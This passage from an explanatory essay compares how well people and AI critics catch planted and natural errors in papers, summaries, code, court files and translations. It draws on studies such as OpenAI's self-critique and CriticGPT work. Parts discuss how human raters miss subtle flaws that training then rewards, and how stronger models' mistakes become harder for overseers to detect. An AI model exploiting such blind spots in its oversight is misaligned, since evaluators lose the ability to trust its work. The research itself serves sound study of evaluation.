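| GPT-5.5, full instructions | Machine learning | 13.0% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | Machine learning | 4.0% | 76.7% |

On the machine learning papers, Gemini with the short request and Skepthical had almost the same false alarm rate, but Skepthical found seven times as many errors. An author who checked only whether the comments were valid would have had no reason to prefer one to the other. On astrophysics, Claude with the short request had the lowest false alarm rate but missed nearly two thirds of the errors. A low false alarm rate was therefore not evidence of high recall, though Skepthical shows that it did not have to mean low recall.

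The false alarm figures are less certain than the recall figures. They leave out flags that the judges considered ambiguous, so the true precision of Claude with the short request may be below 99%. For flags about general matters, the correlation between any two of the judging models was only 0.32 to 0.58. The correlation was at least 0.90 for decisions about whether a review had found a planted error, because the judges had a description of the error to compare with the review. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions on a single paper and disagreed with five, all of which had credited a reviewer with finding an error. Correcting them would lower measured recall on that paper from 34.8% to 31.1%.

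Citation errors were the hardest to find in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical caught 46.7% of them, and no other system caught more than 28.9%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have downloaded the cited papers to check the citations, but it never did. In the machine learning papers, where the models seemed to have more information about the literature, several systems caught more than half.

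These tests also bear on Greenhalgh's objection, because an AI reviewer might stop looking once it has found a blatant error. Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign of this. The systems caught 47% of errors when the worst of the other errors in the copy was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant, differences small enough to be due to chance. The presence of a worse error therefore does not easily explain the missed ones, although the researchers did not test copies with only one error.

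Users of a review system are poorly placed to notice how many errors it misses. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best system they tested, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of them. They also collected votes from people who used OpenAIReview on their own papers. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1, and most complaints were about false alarms and trivial comments. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that precision is the system's main weakness in practice. But users vote on the comments they receive, so their votes don't reflect missed errors that they don't know about.

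Combining different models helps. Nguyen and colleagues ran six models in OpenAIReview, and together the models caught 83.3% of the planted errors. Litvak also got better results by pooling different systems, but found that running the same model three times added nothing. In Son and colleagues' tests, however, o3 found 18.4% of errors in one attempt and 37.8% in four, so repetition may help when a model finds errors inconsistently.

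A second system helps more when it misses different errors from the first. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 80% of the 45 numerical errors and Claude Code, with the full instructions, found 91%. The correlation between the errors they found was only about 0.04, which was a good sign because it meant that each system caught most of what the other missed. Together they would have missed about one error. For citation errors the correlation was equally low, but the two systems found only 46.7% and 26.7% of the errors, so together they would still have missed about 18 of the 45.

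## Summaries written to mislead

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained a language model to criticise summaries and tested whether its criticisms helped people find flaws (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Unlike the medical journals' experiments, this one measured both precision and recall for the same reviewers.

Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as what a news article said about measures against the coronavirus. Paid contractors, called labellers, wrote an honest summary and then a second one meant to mislead. The flaw in the second had to be severe and clearly wrong, but slow to find. For example, it might contradict an obscure passage or omit an easily overlooked detail. The labeller recorded the intended flaw, usually only one per summary, so it served as a planted error.

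Other labellers, who had not seen the text before, then listed every criticism they could think of for a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms by the model, each with the model's own helpfulness score, and could adopt any of them with a click. Finally, the writers of the misleading summaries judged whether each criticism was valid and whether anyone had caught the intended flaw.

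### Similar precision, different recall

| Misleading summaries | Labellers alone | Labellers with the model's criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated from the other rows) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

Labellers working alone were right in about three quarters of their objections, but they missed the intended flaw about three quarters of the time.

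Labellers with the model's help wrote more valid criticisms and more invalid ones, in almost the same proportion as labellers without help, so precision hardly changed. Someone who checked only whether the criticisms were valid would have concluded that the help made no difference. Counting the valid criticisms would have shown an improvement, but not that labellers with help still missed the intended flaw in 55% of summaries.

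One published example concerns the duties of Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office and its Ministry of Internal Affairs. To mislead, the writer replaced "the police service" with "the judges" in a sentence about how the ministry prevents crime. The labeller who worked alone made two criticisms, both about duties the summary left out. These were probably fair, since a labeller who read the honest version complained about the same omissions, but neither concerned the judges. The labeller with help adopted a model-written criticism that identified the flaw. Both labellers gave the summary 5 out of 7.

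In the same example, both reviewers of the misleading summary may also have missed an error. Both versions of the summary list "protecting ordinary citizens" among the duties of the Prosecutor's Office, but one reader of the honest version objected that the article doesn't mention this. If that reader is right, the misleading summary had a second error, which its writer had not recorded either.

In another example, about the Isle of Man Treasury, the writer deleted a sentence saying that there were almost 50 responsibilities in all. Neither the labeller who worked alone nor the one with help noticed the omission. The errors that every AI system missed in the test by Litvak were also omissions.

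### How far to trust the two figures

The difference in recall is unlikely to be due to chance. Each recall figure has a standard error of five percentage points, so the 18-point gap is about two and a half times its own standard error. The individual figures are less certain, and the true recall of labellers working alone could be anywhere from about 17% to 37%.

The precision figures depend on writers' judgements of criticisms of their own summaries. A writer might reject a fair criticism out of pride, or accept a doubtful one because the summary was meant to be bad. Either tendency would probably affect both groups of labellers, so the comparison between 73% and 71% is more reliable than either figure alone. The writers also decided whether a criticism covered the intended flaw, which takes some judgement when the criticism is vague.

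The 27% applies only to flaws that someone had tried to hide, and people may find ordinary mistakes more easily. Some of the intended flaws were not subtle, though. In two of the ten published examples, the misleading summary stated that the text contained no answer, and the labellers working alone caught both. The figure also excludes other errors in the summaries. Labellers working alone made 0.18 valid and novel criticisms per summary, so the writers' lists of flaws were incomplete.

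The instructions might also explain some of the misses, because labellers were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. But they had no time limit and were also told to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time. If they followed this instruction, they stopped when they thought they had found nearly everything. Unlike the referee who told the BMJ that three fatal flaws were enough, they had no reason to withhold a criticism.

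More suggestions might have raised recall further. In an earlier trial, labellers made an average of 0.74 criticisms without help, 1.06 when they saw four of the model's criticisms, and 1.31 when they saw eight.

### Ordinary answers that looked flawless

Saunders and colleagues also gave labellers model-written summaries with no planted flaw. Labellers working alone found a fault in 54% of them and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. Those with help found a fault in 78% and rated them 4.9 on average. If all the faults were real, more than half of the summaries that labellers passed when working alone were flawed.

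Some of the faults were probably not real, or not important. The model had to produce criticisms even of a perfect summary, and labellers may have accepted bad ones. Saunders and colleagues used the misleading summaries to check for this, and precision barely fell. It could still be lower for summaries with fewer real flaws. They also acknowledge that some criticisms were nit-picking. With help, labellers reported more major and critical flaws, but minor criticisms increased most. The 78% is therefore not the share of summaries that a reviewer should have rejected.

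The scores next to the model's criticisms could have made labellers too trusting. In experiments described in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked facts with an AI assistant tended to rely too much on its verdict when they also saw either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning.

### Better models, less visible flaws

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing capability. Labellers judged fewer than 15% of the weakest model's answers to be free of faults, compared with more than 30% of the best model's. This could mean that the better model made fewer mistakes, that its mistakes were harder to see, or both. We can't tell which from the percentages alone, because the other experiment showed that labellers often miss flaws.

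To separate the two explanations, Saunders and colleagues looked only at answers in which a labeller had found a flaw. Even then, models produced helpful criticisms less often when the answer came from a more capable model, so at least part of the difference was because the flaws were harder to identify. The more capable models were also better critics, and this improvement outweighed the added difficulty when each model criticised its own answers. The researchers saw no strong reason to expect this pattern to continue in general.

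In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect when the checker stayed the same and the model being checked improved. The language model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions to mathematics problems from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution. The weaker models' wrong solutions more often contained obvious defects, such as contradictions, whereas a strong model might make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Most checkers reliably accepted correct solutions, whichever model wrote them, so testing the checkers on correct solutions would not have revealed the problem.

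*Hard2Verify*, a 2025 benchmark of difficult mathematics, provides some contrary evidence. Three leading models were more accurate at judging the steps of their own solutions than at writing them. But their judging accuracy also counts the correct steps they accepted, so it does not show how many wrong steps they caught.

### Detecting a flaw without naming it

A reviewer can sense that something is wrong without being able to say what. Saunders and colleagues tested whether this happens to language models. They had each model write two answers to the same question, then chose between the answers in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a criticism of each answer, people judged how valid and severe the criticisms were, and the answer with the less serious criticism was chosen. If the estimates lead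 to better choices than the criticisms do, the estimates must contain information that the criticisms leave out.

For summaries, the estimate picked better answers than the criticisms did. This advantage, which the researchers call the gap between discrimination and critique, was about the same for small and large models. It also appeared in a type of logic puzzle, but the criticisms worked better for addition problems and multiple-choice reading questions. The criticisms had extra help because people or a program checked them.

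The researchers found the same gap when they gave their largest model pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading. The model's estimate identified the honest summary more accurately than its score for the best of several criticisms did. Generating more criticisms helped, but accuracy seemed to level off below that of the estimate. Someone who reads only a model's criticisms could therefore miss a warning that the model can give.

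But a better estimate does not prove that the model has identified a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model with no specific criticism to offer might still predict a flaw because it recognises the writing style of a labeller who often makes mistakes.

Later researchers have measured something similar by asking models where an error is. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) replaced one step in each of 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems with an illogical one. Three models reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but identified the altered step in only 56% to 68%. Much of this difference could come from false alarms, because the same models also reported an error in 40% to 55% of the original solutions. A model that reports errors this often will often flag a flawed solution without having noticed the flaw.

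A model may also point to the right sentence without understanding the error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of medical notes that were identical except for an error in one. Models often judged both notes to be erroneous. On one set of notes, they cited the sentence with the error in about 70% of these pairs. In 38%, they cited the relevant sentence in both notes, so they objected to it whether or not it was wrong.

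The reasons models give can also be wrong when their verdicts are right. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) asked four recent models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. In about 60% of the cases where the models correctly judged code to be vulnerable, they made claims that were made up or impossible to verify. They named the right type of flaw in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable code. But their verdicts were correct only 46% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the results are poor evidence that the models had detected flaws they could not name.

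Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, provide better evidence that models can detect mistakes without reporting them. They inserted a mistake such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the working that models write before answering a school mathematics problem. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their working still led to a wrong one, and openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. But when the models' own working went wrong, they gave the right answer only about one time in ten. The inserted mistakes may have been unusually easy to recognise.

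### Later tests of people with AI help

Saunders and colleagues used models from 2022 that had learned only by imitating human examples. OpenAI later used more advanced methods to train a model to critique code, and other researchers have repeated parts of the experiment with newer models.

People will agree that many errors are real after failing to find them themselves. In *FactReview* (2026), an evaluation of an AI system that checks research papers, ten graduate students assessed 36 papers. After checking the evidence, they accepted 84.6% of the system's findings that were absent from the human reports. The system found only 77.2% of the confirmed problems in the human reports.

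Newer models also still miss flaws planted to look plausible. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models on pairs of proposals for machine learning experiments that differed by one serious flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, although comparing two versions should be easier than reviewing one. They tended to prefer proposals that were specific and followed standard practice, even when those features contained the flaw.

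*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) measured precision and recall with and without help, as Saunders and colleagues had done, but in real court files. A court grants a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. The researchers had 66 law students check debt cases against seven legal requirements, half of them with an AI assistant that cited passages in the files. They used the majority view of three trained annotators to establish which requirements each case failed.

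For one requirement, that the creditor should not ask for more than the original complaint did, the pattern was the same as for the misleading summaries. With the assistant's help, recall rose from 61% to 94%, while precision went only from 46% to 49%. The researchers caution that the rise in recall came from only one or two cases. For most other requirements, the assistant mainly improved precision. For example, when students working alone checked the date of the last payment, they caught 91% of the defects, but only 41% of their objections were correct. With help, they caught 97% of the defects, and 57% of their objections were correct.

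These students had the opposite problem from the labellers, probably in part because they had to give a verdict on every requirement instead of listing whatever they noticed. The court's staff spend about four minutes on a case and had no standard checklist. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out a default judgment, and the court had granted all six.

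## Bugs inserted into code and answers rated flawless

Two years after the experiment with misleading summaries, OpenAI tried a similar method on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe CriticGPT, a version of the language model GPT-4 that the company trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI has since built a more capable reviewer, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment. The experiments are still useful because they show how people behave both when someone has described a bug to them and when nobody has.

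OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, contractors rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to write answers with high predicted ratings. If a contractor misses a bug and gives the answer full marks, training rewards the bug. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT grew more accurate, its mistakes became subtler and so harder for contractors to spot.

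### How contractors inserted the bugs

The contractors started from ChatGPT answers that were mostly Python code. They added a subtle bug to the code, then described it as if they had caught it in a review. In the paper's example, a function should create a list of several separate empty lists. The altered version creates one empty list and refers to it several times, so changing one entry changes them all.

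The contractor then ran an AI critic on the altered code and was supposed to keep inserting trickier bugs until the critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but the check made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

Other contractors from the same pool reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per task. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline tasks but declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English.

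Finally, raters compared four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They had the description of the bug and scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned that bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it included an invented problem. Nobody rated their own critique in these tests. When contractors rated their own critiques during training data collection, they typically gave higher scores than independent raters did.

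### What people and models caught

CriticGPT caught the most inserted bugs, and ordinary ChatGPT also caught substantially more than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues show the catch rates in a bar chart without printing the percentages. They report that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of this code to the contractors' critiques more than 80% of the time.

The selection of bugs should have put the models at a disadvantage, because contractors checked that an AI critic sometimes missed each bug but not whether people did. CriticGPT had an advantage from training on bugs of the same kind, but ChatGPT had no such training, so this cannot be the only reason the models did better than people.

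McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' critiques and give three reasons for the shortfall, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments than they did with AI help, they sometimes didn't know the Python library involved, and some bugs were hard to spot. The researchers think some people could surely outperform the models, but these contractors were representative of those who rated ChatGPT's answers.

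The contractors' critiques contained far fewer invented bugs than either model's, and far fewer nitpicks, which are complaints too minor to be useful.

OpenAI also trained classifiers to label code as altered or unaltered, without naming a bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Saunders and colleagues had found the opposite for summaries, where a model's estimate that an answer was flawed contained information that its criticisms left out. The 54% does not show that critiques work better overall, because these cases were chosen for the classifier's failures and any other method will look good on them.

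### Agreeing about a bug that someone has described

Raters agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than about any other question. A rater only has to read the description of the bug and look for it in the critique. They agreed much less about whether a critique was comprehensive. To judge that, a rater has to know what else is wrong with the code, and a critique that misses a serious bug will be rated comprehensive if the rater misses it too.

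McAleese and colleagues suggest that raters agreed more about the inserted bug because the question is more objective, which is probably part of the explanation. Raters also agreed less about nitpicks, although both could read them in the critique, so they must have differed over what counts as a nitpick. When rating comprehensiveness, they can similarly differ over which omissions are severe, but they can also notice different problems. The level of agreement does not show how much of the disagreement comes from each of these differences.

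The description also helped with overall judgements. Two raters often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code was better. They agreed significantly more when the code contained an inserted bug and the raters had a description of it.

OpenAI inserted bugs partly because McAleese and colleagues expected that contractors rating critiques of unaltered code might struggle to spot important problems the critiques had missed. According to automated tests, critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, and the researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings caused this. Raters' agreement about bugs that had been described to them therefore made the ratings more useful for training, but it does not show how many bugs they would have found without a description.

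### Answers that one contractor had rated flawless

A flawless rating can also be checked by having someone else rate the same answer. OpenAI had a second contractor rate answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". The second contractor gave a rating as poor as those described below only 6% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the answers were good only if the second contractor was likely to notice a serious flaw. The table is based on the assumption that every poor rating was justified.

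| Chance that the second contractor notices a serious flaw | Share of "flawless" answers with a serious flaw | Poor ratings from the second contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 6% |
| 50% | 12% | 6% |
| 25% | 24% | 6% |
| 10% | 60% | 6% |

The last row is implausible, but the 6% alone doesn't rule it out. The chance of noticing a flaw is also probably lower here than in ordinary work, because the first contractor missed every flaw in these answers, and a flaw that one person misses is more likely to be hard for another to notice. But if some of the poor ratings were too harsh, fewer answers were flawed than the table suggests.

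McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large number of the "flawless" answers. Whenever it flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. The researchers report that CriticGPT found hundreds of errors this way, even though most of the tasks did not involve code and OpenAI had trained it to critique only code.

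The 6% and 24% describe different sets of answers, so they do not show that the critique made people four times as likely to notice a serious flaw. The 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general, whereas the 24% comes only from those the critic objected to. Suppose there were 1,000 "flawless" answers and the critic objected to 250. Contractors would then have lowered the rating of 60, which is 6% of the 1,000 and no more than a second contractor would have marked down without help. The critic would mainly have saved work, since contractors would have found those 60 by reading 250 answers instead of 1,000. If the critic had objected to 800, contractors would have lowered the rating of 192, or more than 19% of the 1,000.

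A critique can also sway its reader. OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes gave wrong ratings after seeing bugs that a model had invented, and McAleese and colleagues note that contractors may struggle to verify obscure claims in a critique. Some of the 24% may therefore have deserved their original rating.

A fairer test would use only answers the critic had objected to, and show the critique to a randomly chosen half of the second contractors. The difference between the two halves would measure the effect of seeing the critique. Someone would still have to check the alleged problems carefully to learn how much of that effect came from real flaws.

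### Inserted bugs and bugs people had already caught

OpenAI also tested its critics on natural bugs, taken from ChatGPT answers that a contractor had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. People found these bugs more easily than the inserted ones, and they were less severe on average, as one would expect of bugs that someone had already caught.

A test built from such bugs leaves out every error that the first reviewer missed, so it overestimates recall, just as the tests based on the two experts' surgery labels do. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a test of OpenAI's later reviewer has a related limitation because the test included only issues that humans had already identified.

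For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs from the history of open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the new code became part of the project. The other half got past review and were reported and fixed later. The researchers gave AI reviewers the original code changes and counted how many of the bugs appeared among each reviewer's top five comments.

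| AI reviewer | Bugs that human reviewers had caught | Bugs that had slipped past review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |

All ten models tested did worse on the bugs that had slipped past review, by between 15 and 23 percentage points. Other differences between the two groups of code changes could explain part of the gap. But a developer who tested a reviewer only on the first group would overestimate its performance, and the test would leave out the errors people most need help finding.

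Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. This counts all 500 bugs that people caught and 64.2% of the 500 that they missed. Neither group includes bugs that nobody reported, so their true combined recall is probably lower.

Inserted bugs avoid this bias but introduce another, since they may not resemble the mistakes a model makes on its own. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Compared with ChatGPT, its basic version therefore did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. The full version also appeared much further ahead of people on inserted bugs, where raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time, compared with 63% on natural bugs.

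### Longer critiques and invented bugs

One of CriticGPT's published critiques concerns a program that should open files only in a folder called "/safedir". The program checks whether a file's location starts with those characters, so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT caught this security flaw but exaggerated several lesser problems, such as the program opening files only for reading. In another critique, of a program that encrypts messages, it reported at least one bug that does not exist.

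McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims was more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include nitpicks and invented ones. To control this trade-off, they had the model generate 28 possible critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

score = r + λh

Here r is the rating that a model trained on human judgements predicts for the critique, h is the number of code passages the critique comments on, and λ is the bonus for each passage. Suppose a critique that comments on two passages has a predicted rating of 3, and one that comments on five has a predicted rating of 2. The shorter critique scores higher with a bonus of 0.2 (3.4 to 3), but the longer one scores higher with a bonus of 0.5 (4.5 to 4).

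OpenAI could therefore move towards higher recall or higher precision without retraining the critic. The standard version of CriticGPT commented on about four passages on average. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best ratings of ChatGPT's answers, because collecting data and training a model separately for each setting would have been too expensive.

Repeated checking catches more errors but also rejects correct work. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had AI auditors read short programs, 110 of which passed the tests their author could see but failed hidden ones. One reading by the main auditor rejected 10.7% of these faulty programs on average. Eight readings together rejected 30.0%, counting a program as rejected if any reading rejected it, but they also rejected 16.0% of the correct programs. Eight readings would have rejected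 about 60% of the faulty programs if all had been equally easy to recognise and the readings independent, but the same faulty programs tended to pass each time.

Some of these misses may not be the auditors' fault. Of the faulty programs, 57 were not rejected in any reading by the first three groups of models. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the instructions left unclear what the program should do in the case the hidden test checked. An auditor could hardly be expected to find such an error, but missing it still lowers measured recall.

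### People working with an AI review

Contractors with CriticGPT's help started from its critique and could edit it. They often deleted some of its comments but less often added new ones. Their critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, so the contractors mainly improved precision.

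For natural bugs, raters preferred these joint critiques to those of unaided contractors 60.4% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques 62.8% of the time. There is therefore no sign that the contractors' editing made CriticGPT's critiques more convincing overall.

A ready-made review can also narrow what people look at. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review small programs in which they had planted 48 issues, mostly poor structure or documentation. Some developers started from a review by GPT-4 and kept 89% of the issues it raised. Yet they found a median of 50% of the planted issues, the same as developers who started without one. The AI reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers added few others. They concentrated on the lines the AI had commented on, while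 developers working alone spread their comments over more of the code.

GPT-4's reviews contained fewer of the planted issues than developers found by themselves, which may be why the reviews helped less than CriticGPT's critiques. The experiment was also small, with 24 reviews in each group, so its results are compatible with the AI review having either halved or doubled the odds of finding an issue.

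Another group received reviews that listed every planted issue, and kept almost all of the issues. These developers rated their confidence in their final reviews at 3.8 out of 5 on average. Those who worked alone averaged 3.5, and the difference was not significant. So developers who had missed half of the planted issues were about as confident as those who had a complete list. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers finish their own review before looking at an AI review.

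### Hard competition problems

For most of their work, McAleese and colleagues assumed that people who see more of an answer's problems will rate it more accurately. They tested this on difficult competition-style programming problems, where a set of tests can establish whether a solution works. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with an AI critique of each. They had 20 minutes to decide which was correct and could not run the code.

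The critiques did not significantly improve their choices. The critic, an early version that wrote a single critique of each solution, could not spot the bugs in the wrong solutions. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had used far more computing power on the solutions than on the critiques. ChatGPT could rarely solve problems this hard, so they had generated many attempts to get a correct one.

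The contractors also became much less accurate as the problems got harder, so they most needed help choosing a solution on the problems where the critic was of little use. A list of objections to each solution doesn't help them choose if it leaves out the bug that makes one of the solutions fail.

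## Professional translators who check a translation twice

Developers of translation software pay professional translators to mark the errors in its output. When a second translator reviews the marks, the changes show how many marks were acceptable and how many errors the first translator missed.

### How translators mark errors

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) adapted a widely used method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), for machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Translators compare the source text with the translation one segment (one or more sentences) at a time and highlight every error they find. They give each error a category, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and a severity. Major errors may mislead or confuse the reader, while minor errors are noticeable imperfections.

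A major error normally adds 5 points to a segment's score, a minor error 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. Lower scores are better. A segment with no marked errors scores zero, whether it has no errors or the translator missed them all. Translators mark at most five errors per segment, so a list can be incomplete even if the translator noticed every error.

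Freitag and colleagues gave each translator about the same number of segments from every translation system. For Chinese-to-English translations, the strictest translator still gave 79% more penalty points per segment than the most lenient. That translator may have found more errors, judged them more severely or raised more false alarms, and the totals do not show which.

### Revising a finished list

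For *MQM Re-Annotation*, researchers at Google used news translations from a 2023 competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Three translators independently marked errors in each document. One later revised their own marks, while the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised marks made by an automatic system. When revising, the translators could keep, change, delete or add marks, and the researchers did not tell them who or what had made the original ones.

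The table gives the changes as percentages of the number of marks on the original list. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Original marks made by | Languages | Kept | Altered | Deleted | Added | Original list's recall is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | Chinese to English | 81.3% | 7.8% | 10.9% | 30.1% | 75% |
| The same translator | English to German | 83.4% | 6.4% | 10.2% | 41.0% | 69% |
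| Another translator | Chinese to English | 61.9% | 12.8% | 25.3% | 59.2% | 56% |
| Another translator | English to German | 67.3% | 11.7% | 20.9% | 54.6% | 59% |
| An automatic system | Chinese to English | 48.0% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 173.8% | 29% |
| An automatic system | English to German | 47.5% | 27.6% | 24.9% | 202.1% | 27% |

Suppose one translator marks 100 errors in a translation from Chinese. A second translator keeps or alters about 75 of them and adds 59, for a total of 134. The first translator found 75 of these 134, or 56%. For English to German, the first translator found 79 of 134, or 59%. True recall is lower if there are errors that both translators missed.

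These ceilings depend on the additions being real errors. If only half were real, the ceilings would be 72% and 74%. If all the additions were real but the second translator should not have deleted any marks, the ceilings would be 63% and 65%. The ceilings are also approximate, because the calculation combines published averages that weight each translator's percentages equally, however many marks the translator started with.

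Differences in standards between translators could explain some of the marks they added to a colleague's list, but not the marks they added to their own. Translators kept or altered about 90% of their own marks and still added 30% and 41%. Some may have become stricter in the meantime, but the simplest explanation is that they had missed errors the first time.

Translators kept or altered 71% and 75% of the automatic marks, compared with 75% and 79% of a colleague's marks. But the upper bound on recall, the share of all errors found, was only about half as high for the automatic systems. A developer who looked only at how many marks translators accepted would have thought the automatic systems were nearly as good as people.

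The second translator had already marked the same translation independently, so some of the additions were probably errors from that earlier list. This does not affect the ceiling, because the first translator had missed them either way.

### Accepting an error and finding it

The translators' independent lists had much less in common than the acceptance rates suggest. The Google researchers compared them using character F1, which measures the overlap between highlighted characters and gives half credit where the severities differ. The scores were only 0.31 to 0.35. Under the assumptions of Pólya's proofreading formula, this would mean that each translator found about a third of the errors, but the score also falls when two translators notice the same error and highlight different words.

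That explains only part of the low overlap. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared independent annotations from the same 2023 competition using a more lenient measure, which matched two marks if they shared even one character, whatever their category or severity. F1 was still only 0.51. For segments that a translator had left unmarked, F1 was 0.10, so if two translators each found 10 segments free of errors, they would typically agree on only one. Most of the segments were long, and translators often disagreed about whether a small imperfection was an error.

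Almaghout and colleagues also found very high agreement among annotators who scored translations into Egyptian Arabic in the 2025 competition. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was above 0.90. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and annotators were told to score these zero. This one obvious error decided most of the scores, so the high agreement is not evidence that annotators found subtler errors.

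### False marks that translators kept

Translators may also accept a mark because it is already there. When the Google researchers mixed randomly placed false marks with a translator's own, translators kept an average of 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in English-to-German ones. They altered another 5% and 4%, respectively. A few translators who accepted far more false marks than the rest raised these averages.

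The acceptance rates therefore overstate precision. Suppose translators accept every genuine mark and, as in this test, keep or alter 18% of false marks in one language pair and 29% in the other. Acceptance rates of 75% and 79% would then correspond to a precision of about 70% in both pairs. Precision could be lower, because a colleague's false alarm is usually more plausible than a random mark, or higher, because translators may delete some genuine marks.

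Deference can also inflate the estimate of recall. If the second translator accepts a false alarm, the calculation counts it as a real error that the first translator found, so the true ceiling is lower than the one in the table.

### When rising agreement is good evidence

The Google researchers had no complete list of errors to compare the revised lists with, so they tested whether revision made separate groups of translators agree more. For each document, they compared the list that one translator had made and revised alone with a list that the other two had produced between them. Nobody had worked on both lists or seen the other group's marks.

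Agreement between the two groups, measured by character F1, rose from 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39 after both had revised their lists. If the additions had been mostly arbitrary, they would rarely have matched the other group's marks, and agreement would probably have fallen. Agreement rose by about 0.02 even when only the translator working alone had revised a list, so that translator must have added some errors that the others had already marked.

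In the example of the thousand sentences, agreement fell when one reviewer found errors that both had missed. Here it rose because many of the newly flagged errors were ones the other group also found, either before or during its own revision. This is good evidence that recall improved.

Longer lists also overlap more by chance, which could account for part of the rise. But the two groups agreed more often about which of two translations was better, or whether they were equally good. This agreement rose from about 57% to 65% for English to German, and from about 53% to 57% for Chinese to English. Neither measure shows how many errors both groups still missed.

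If both groups had started from the same marks, rising agreement would have meant much less, because two translators who accept every mark without reading the text will agree perfectly without finding any new errors.

Agreement can rise while translators mark fewer errors. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, expected that showing translators several translations of the same text side by side would help them notice errors they would otherwise miss. When translators saw three translations at once instead of one, the average difference between two people's scores fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100, but the number of errors they marked also fell, from 1.9 to 1.5 per segment. The researchers take the closer scores as a sign of better quality. However, translators may have raised fewer false alarms, missed more errors, or both, and we can't tell which from the closer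 scores.

### Starting from an AI system's marks

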